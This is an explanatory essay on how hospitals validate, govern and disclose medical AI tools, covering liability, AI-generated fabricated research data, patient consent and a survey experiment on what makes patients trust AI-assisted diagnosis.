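Before buying a sepsis alert, a hospital should find out whether the FDA has authorized it and for what use. It should ask how many cases the alert missed and how often it was wrong, broken down by patient group, and whether the test patients resembled its own. In *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024), Mayo Clinic staff call such bias audits necessary but warn that a system with no measured bias may still be unacceptable. Before clinicians start using the alert, the hospital can run it silently for a few months and compare its warnings with what happened to patients. It should also budget for training and monitoring, which can cost a great deal on top of the license.

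After installing an AI tool, the hospital has to keep measuring how accurate its alerts are and what clinicians do with them, because patients, treatments and the software change. Someone must also have the authority to switch the tool off. A surgeons' white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, proposes giving this job to a chief health AI officer, who would vet new models, track their performance and retire poor ones. It compares bedside oversight to the work of hospital pharmacists, who monitor whether staff are using drugs properly.

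Few hospitals seem to do all this. In a December 2025 survey cited in ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, 84 percent of responding healthcare organizations had an AI governance committee, but having a committee doesn't mean an organization can test a model. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* also found monitoring practices underdeveloped, though some staff were inventing their own. One interviewee wanted something like a car's service manual, with fixed intervals for checking whether the data or the model's performance had shifted.

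Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a health system is justified in using an AI tool only if there is sufficient evidence for it, and that telling patients about the tool can't make up for weak evidence. If Califf is right, many hospitals can't tell whether they meet this standard.

### What the JAMA Summit recommended

The JAMA Summit report starts from the same shortage of evidence and explains why better evaluation is both desirable and hard to get. Randomized trials, the usual way to establish that a treatment works, are slow and expensive, and a tool with many uses might need several. Researchers had to enroll more than 400,000 people to find out whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat. Evaluating a tool can cost more than developing it, and when the FDA doesn't require an evaluation, developers tend to measure what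 helps sales, such as revenue or subscriber loyalty.

The authors call for faster ways to evaluate how AI tools affect health. These could include trials run through the medical record system, in which software assigns patients or clinics to different versions of a tool and outcomes come from the record. They also want a nationally representative data system, because the hospitals best able to test AI may differ from the other places that will use it. The system would start with past records and eventually support rapid trials across many health systems.

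Their report describes the problems with regulation more than it proposes solutions. It describes a patchwork in which the FDA covers devices, the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims by consumer apps, and another federal office runs voluntary certification of medical record software. They want regulators, developers and health systems to work together throughout a product's life instead of handing it from one to the next. They also mention that states might one day license AI agents as "digital physicians", since a model that can attempt almost any medical task doesn't fit rules built around one intended use.

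They want hospitals to monitor whether patients benefit, while most current schemes track only safety or compliance with procedures. They suggest that the federal government fund research on methods and help make hospitals' data systems compatible, as it once subsidized electronic records. The incentives are the weakest part of the plan. Many parties would gain from better evidence, but the plan identifies none who must pay for it, and a hospital that funds a careful study shares the benefit with every competitor that reads the results.

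### Who is liable when a patient is hurt?

A patient harmed by an AI tool generally has to rely on ordinary injury law and can try to sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer. As of 2024, US courts had not directly ruled on liability for AI in healthcare.

To win against a clinician, a patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and that this caused an injury. Suppose the software recommends a drug that doctors don't normally use for the patient's condition. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient will probably be liable, while one who prescribes the usual drug generally won't be, even if the software was right. This encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, at least until following it becomes accepted practice. Jurors may accept doctors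 following such advice before the courts do. When Tobia and colleagues put such cases to 2,000 people, participants tended to find it reasonable for a doctor to follow the AI's unusual advice.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable for a contractor's negligence if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. Courts require hospitals to check doctors' competence and supervise them, and a patient's lawyer could argue that the same duty applies to choosing and monitoring software.

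A claim against the developer would typically allege a defective design or an inadequate warning. But courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the developer can argue that a clinician made the final decision. Some kinds of FDA review can also block state-law claims. Whoever the defendant is, the patient has to prove that the AI's error caused the harm, which is difficult when nobody can reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

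Decision support software can avoid FDA review because a clinician is able to check it, and if the clinician misses an error, they are also the easiest person to sue. Better hospital review would reduce injuries, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for those that still occur.

Spector-Bagdady's 2025 integrity paper discusses malpractice law mainly as a contrast. Under malpractice law, a doctor treating a patient answers for harm after it happens. If the same doctor enrolls the patient in a study, she must follow rules written in advance, and breaking them is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. The paper is about a third situation, in which the research turns out to be false.

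### When AI makes up research data

Federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Since 2005, investigators have also had to show that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice. The rules exclude honest error. Spector-Bagdady illustrates the consequences with a 1986 immunology paper whose authors included the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. A junior scientist spent a year trying to replicate the work. The researchers retracted the paper for erroneous data in 1991 but were eventually cleared of misconduct. Their lack of intent did not help the people who had relied on the paper.

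She began applying this problem to AI in a 2023 editorial, *Generative-AI-Generated Challenges for Health Data Research*. Earlier AI had required programming skill, which limited who could misuse it, but anyone could ask ChatGPT a question and paste the answer into a paper, along with any invented data or sources. An NIH official had warned that scientists used such tools in grant applications "at their own risk", and Spector-Bagdady asked, without answering, what the standard for blame should be. She also wrote that generative AI could make up data "intentionally", but by 2025 she described the technology as unable to act with intent. The correction strengthens her case, because if the software cannot intend to deceive and the researcher did not, a rule based on intent may hold nobody responsible.

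A hypothetical researcher uses a language model to extract blood pressure readings from 2,000 clinic notes. Forty of the notes contain no reading, and the model supplies plausible numbers instead. She checks 50 notes against the originals, finds no mistakes and publishes a result that depends partly on the invented values. Another team designs a study around her result. The 40 readings are fabricated in the ordinary sense of the word, but she neither knew nor intended this.

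It is harder to say whether she was reckless. In a 2018 case, an administrative judge found that the scientist Kreipke had acted recklessly because he knew his laboratory's records were disorganized and still assumed its material was reliable. By analogy, anyone who knows that language models invent things should verify the models' output. Under rules revised in 2024, however, recklessness means "indifference to a known risk", and a researcher who checked 50 notes was not indifferent. She would probably have a good defense of honest error. The journal could retract the paper, but the other team would already have lost time and money.

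In 2025, Spector-Bagdady proposed setting standards in advance and holding researchers to them directly. In her example, if accepted practice is to disclose that AI generated a figure, failing to disclose it should bring a response even if nobody can prove that the figure is false. In the blood pressure case, a standard might require the researcher to name the model, keep its output and trace every value to a source note. Tracing the values would have revealed the forty invented ones before she published, and skipping that step would have broken the rule even if every number had been correct. The 2024 revision may provide a legal opening for such standards, because it ties "accepted practices" to the federally funded research community's professional codes and norms, and that community can write them.

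Her second reason for acting in advance is that deliberate fraud is becoming harder to prove. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published COVID-19 papers supposedly based on records from 671 hospitals, and the World Health Organization paused trials in response. The papers were discredited after other scientists questioned the data and the lead authors admitted they had never reviewed it. Today a fraudster could supply a fabricated dataset. Researchers reporting in *JAMA Ophthalmology* had GPT-4 invent data favoring one surgical procedure over another, and the result looked authentic under expert analysis.

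Disclosure alone would be a weak rule against this kind of fraud, since someone willing to invent a dataset will also lie about how it was made. Many journals already require authors to disclose their use of AI, but Spector-Bagdady acknowledges that the consequences of not disclosing are unclear and that undeclared use appears widespread. A duty to keep source records would be harder to evade, because an auditor could ask the hospital whether the patients exist. It would also take up honest researchers' time, and she has elsewhere criticized research rules for being stricter than the risk warrants. She would presumably answer that the risk here is high. But requiring the same records for a chart with AI-drafted labels as for a drug trial would be too strict for the chart, which is the kind of rule she objects to.

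## Can consent, disclosure or certification earn patients' trust?

A hospital that has checked an AI tool still has to decide what to tell patients about it, and many patients are already wary. Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults in mid-2023 for *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*. About 66 percent had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58 percent had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool didn't harm them.

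People who trusted the health system in general had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI, while those who had experienced discrimination in care had lower odds. Knowledge of AI, which the survey measured with a single true-or-false question, was not significantly associated with trust. The survey can't establish what causes trust, but it gives some reason to doubt that explaining the technology would be enough to earn it.

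### Consent needs a real choice

Spector-Bagdady and the ethicist Alex John London wrote their March 2025 editorial about the limits of consent. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult commits battery unless the patient has agreed. But consent has this effect only if the patient can refuse and knows enough to decide according to her own values.

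Patients have no such choice about many hospital decisions. A hospital buys equipment and sets rules for keeping operating rooms sterile on behalf of all its patients, and nobody expects each patient to approve them. Adding these matters to an admission form produces what Spector-Bagdady and London call "front-door consent", in which patients, most of whom don't read the form, must accept the terms or go without care at that clinic.

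The editorial applies this distinction to two AI tools. One is a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment. Some patients would rather discuss their mood with a person, while others may find software less embarrassing. The choice depends on personal values, so the clinic should explain the risks, benefits and alternatives and let patients decline.

The other tool is a sepsis alert built into the medical record system. It monitors patients in the background, and usually neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out. The patient needs the alert to be accurate and to work for people like her, and the hospital owes her that whether or not she knows the alert exists.

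In both cases the hospital must first establish that the tool is safe, effective and equitable. A chatbot that regularly misses severe depression does not become acceptable because patients agreed to use it. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen has observed that a doctor's legal duty to disclose AI is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds to believe its recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London understand the legal reasoning, since any reasonable patient would want to know that a diagnostic tool was unproven. But they think a patient's permission doesn't make it ethical for a doctor to use a tool that the doctor has credible reason to believe is faulty.

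One objection is that medicine already lets people accept unproven treatments. Patients join trials of drugs that may not work, and doctors legally prescribe approved drugs for uses that regulators have not reviewed. Trials fit the editorial's argument fairly well, because an IRB judges the risks before anyone asks for consent. Unapproved uses are harder to reconcile with it, since a patient with no good options may reasonably accept weak evidence. The editorial doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a very high standard could keep out tools that are imperfect but better than current care.

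### What should patients be told?

With few exceptions, US doctors have no legal duty to tell patients that AI helped them reach a recommendation, so hospitals largely set their own policies. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues Char and Xu proposed a framework for these policies in *JAMA* in 2025. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), they cited surveys in which 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Even so, they oppose disclosing every tool. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* explains that they consider this impractical and fear it would overwhelm patients and erode trust.

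Under their framework, a hospital considers how great the risk of physical harm is, including how likely an error is to reach the patient, and whether the patient could do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or changing her behavior. It then asks for permission, only informs the patient, or does neither. In the slides *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello adds that a disclosure should cover what the tool does, how it works with the clinician, why the organization believes it improves care, how the organization monitors its performance (including in subgroups), and any choice patients have about the tool.

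Patients have a decision to make about the depression chatbot, but mostly not about the sepsis alert. Mello's slides include a hypothetical alert called VitalSign, which scans 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and warns the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. It is more accurate than the method it replaced. But one patient, Mr. Park, has unusual vital signs because of his underlying conditions and recent surgery, so no alert comes, and he dies of sepsis. Mello uses the case to discuss liability, but it also shows the limits of disclosure, because telling Mr. Park about VitalSign would not have helped him notice that it had missed his sepsis. Nurses might have caught it if they had been instructed to keep up their own checks.

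Mello and her colleagues treat the risk of harm as a reason to tell patients about a tool, while Spector-Bagdady and London treat it first as a reason to ask whether the hospital should be using the tool at all. The two positions are compatible, and the editorial deliberately leaves to others the question of how best to disclose AI.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley goes further and denies that clinicians have a duty to disclose. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), he limits this claim to software that advises a clinician and doesn't keep learning after approval. He addresses only whether clinicians are obligated to disclose, so a hospital could accept his conclusion and still decide that disclosure is wise.

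He rejects four arguments for a duty:

- **Risk.** Some tools are biased or unreliable. Hatherley replies that hospitals and developers should fix these tools, limit their role or not use them, because asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the people who can reduce it.
- **Rights.** Patients might have a right to refuse AI because of reasonable worries about its effects on society. By the same reasoning, he says, they could refuse any healthcare practice that raises reasonable worries, and hospitals might have to maintain scanners without AI for those who objected.
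- **Relevance to the decision.** Many patients might choose differently if they knew. But doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures and past cases without mentioning them, and preferences alone can't create a duty. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, yet the doctor would not have to reveal his sexuality.
- **Autonomy.** Software can have value judgments built in, such as preferring a longer life to a more comfortable one. So can textbooks, and a clinician can still discuss the options with the patient.

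In his reply on risk he warns, as the 2025 editorial does, that disclosure can give hospitals an excuse for using poor tools. His reply on autonomy is less convincing because it works only if the clinician knows which values are built into the software, and that is often difficult with complex commercial models.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, also dispute the comparison between AI and a doctor's other sources, because AI tools usually appear without the clinician asking for them and prompt an action, and the evidence that they help patients is inconsistent. The researchers interviewed 20 members of patient advisory councils at a New Jersey health network. On a five-point scale, members strongly supported telling all patients how AI is used in their care (4.48) but were close to neutral on a right to opt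 out (3.33). This suggests that wanting to know about AI is different from wanting to refuse it, though nearly all the members were white and most had degrees, so the results may not generalize.

Stein and colleagues propose a general notice for low-risk tools, a simple yes-or-no choice for tools such as AI scribes, and full informed consent for high-risk ones. They put less reliable systems in the last group. Spector-Bagdady and London would instead treat poor reliability as a reason to keep the tool out of the clinic.

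### Notice without a choice

Spector-Bagdady supports telling patients about commercial use of their tissue even when they can't refuse it. In a 2022 survey of 2,054 people that she conducted with colleagues, most said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified of commercial use of their specimens, even de-identified ones. They were more likely to want notice of commercial use than of university use. In other surveys she reviewed in 2025, patients were most willing to share data with the hospital they attend and much less willing when an outside company was involved. An emergency such as COVID-19 can make people more willing to share with universities, but willingness to share with companies has stayed low.

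She nevertheless argued in 2023 against asking each patient for permission. Obtaining and tracking consent for every specimen would cost too much, and it could make the collections less diverse because some groups agree less often than others. Asking for consent also may not inform patients. People who have a full conversation with researchers about commercialization learn more about it and say they would be less willing to consent, but knowledge and willingness don't change when people only receive a form that mentions it, as they would at a normal appointment.

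Spector-Bagdady proposed that hospitals notify patients of commercial use without letting them opt out. Patients can lose trust when commercial use surprises them, and she thinks hospitals show more respect by telling them, even if many never read the form. She also expected notice to have little effect on the number of specimens available for research.

Researchers lose few specimens by giving notice, partly because patients who object can't withhold theirs. This compromise is close to the front-door consent she later criticized, since a patient who reads the form and dislikes it can only seek care elsewhere. The two positions are consistent if notice only informs patients and the hospital has to justify the commercial use on other grounds. She also suggested that openness could backfire by changing how patients behave in the clinic or by further marginalizing groups that research has historically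 excluded. She left open whether earlier notice would preserve trust when patients learn that a company has their tissue.

### What makes people choose a visit with AI

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what persuades people to accept medical AI. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, they ran an online experiment with 3,000 US adults between December 11, 2024, and January 1, 2025. They asked each person to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and going to a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model gives an initial diagnosis.

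Respondents then saw six pairs of hypothetical visits. All the visits used AI and cost the same, but they differed in six features:

- how well the AI performed
- whether a clinician was present
- what respondents learned about the training data
- whether the FDA had approved the AI
- whether the Mayo Clinic had certified it
- whether the local hospital had certified it

For each pair, respondents chose the visit they preferred and rated their trust in each diagnosis. With 12 visits per person, the experiment produced 36,000 observations.

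The researchers assigned the features at random, so visits with and without a clinician were otherwise similar on average. The difference in how often people chose them is the average marginal component effect, which measures how much a feature changes the probability that someone picks a visit, averaged over all the other features. A clinician's presence raised that probability by 18.4 percentage points. Since people had to choose one visit from each pair and about half the visits included a clinician, they chose roughly 59 percent of the visits with a clinician and 41 percent of those without. The article says people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but the relative difference is about 45 percent.

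| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
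| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Disproportionately white, male and wealthy training data | No information about the data | No significant change |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | +7.8 points |

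The trust ratings followed much the same pattern. Wadley's University of Michigan news story, *The algorithm will see you now*, reported that accuracy outweighed every other attribute. That is true across the full range tested, but the range started with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's added only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician in the room. For a hospital choosing between a good tool and an excellent one, the clinician may therefore matter more to patients than the extra accuracy.

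The certification results are encouraging for people who want checks outside the FDA. The Mayo Clinic stood in for the proposed assurance laboratories, and its approval counted as much as the FDA's. But the researchers chose Mayo because it is well respected. A new, unknown laboratory might persuade fewer people, at least at first.

Local certification mattered less, although only local review can show whether a tool works in the patient's own hospital. Bracic and colleagues conclude that local review needs more investment. The case for that investment is based on differences between hospitals, however, and the experiment can't show whether patients would value local review more if it were better.

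In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch system that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a clinician and benefits over usual care made patients more likely to trust and accept the device. Details about data privacy and the handling of safety problems had less influence. The rash study found a similar pattern, so its main results don't seem limited to rashes, although both experiments used imaginary products.

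### A warning that changed nothing

Respondents preferred AI trained on data representative of the US population. The most surprising result was that telling them the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people put them off no more than telling them nothing about the data. This information is relevant to diagnosing a rash because medical data often lack diversity and skin-diagnosis tools can be less accurate on some skin tones.

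Respondents may have assumed the worst when they were told nothing, in which case they would have learned little from the warning. They may not have understood why the data mattered for a diagnosis. Some white respondents, who made up about 62 percent of the sample, may have expected the AI to work well for them. The average doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

The result lends some indirect support to the 2025 argument about consent, though the experiment was not designed to test it. If patients don't avoid a tool after learning about a possible source of bias, a hospital can't rely on disclosure to protect them from that bias. Someone has to test the tool on different groups before patients see it. But the editorial's main claim is ethical and would stand even if every patient had fully understood the warning.

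The same experiment shows that some disclosures do change choices. People strongly avoided AI that performed worse than a general practitioner, so they could use a plain statement about results. A hospital might therefore help a patient more by telling her how accurate the tool is for people like her than by describing the data behind it. Mello's advice to explain how the hospital monitors performance in subgroups is consistent with this. The patient would still need another option if the tool performs poorly for people like her.

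### Reassurance and protection

English-speaking adults on an internet panel made these hypothetical choices about one moderately risky condition. Someone with a real rash may not read about certification, and someone with possible cancer may weigh everything differently. The published analysis doesn't show whether several certifications reassure people more than one does. In practice, patients rarely receive any of this information and may not believe it when they do.

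The experiment's 18.4-point effect shows that people prefer to have a human in the loop, meaning a clinician who can check, change or reject the AI's recommendation. But their preference isn't evidence that the clinician would catch errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Nicholson Price, one of the study's authors, told Wadley that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will be available to oversee AI at each visit, or will have the time, training or skill to do it. A hospital could gain unearned trust by having a rushed doctor oversee a mediocre tool.

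The preference for a clinician also conflicts with one of the best reasons to use medical AI, which is to reach people who can't easily see a doctor. The FDA has cleared a system that lets a technician screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Requiring a specialist in the room would reassure patients but defeat much of the system's purpose. The experiment doesn't show how patients would weigh a clinician's involvement against a lower price or a shorter wait, because the two visits in each pair cost the same and neither involved a longer wait. Patients might choose differently if they could see the AI today but had to wait four months for a dermatologist.
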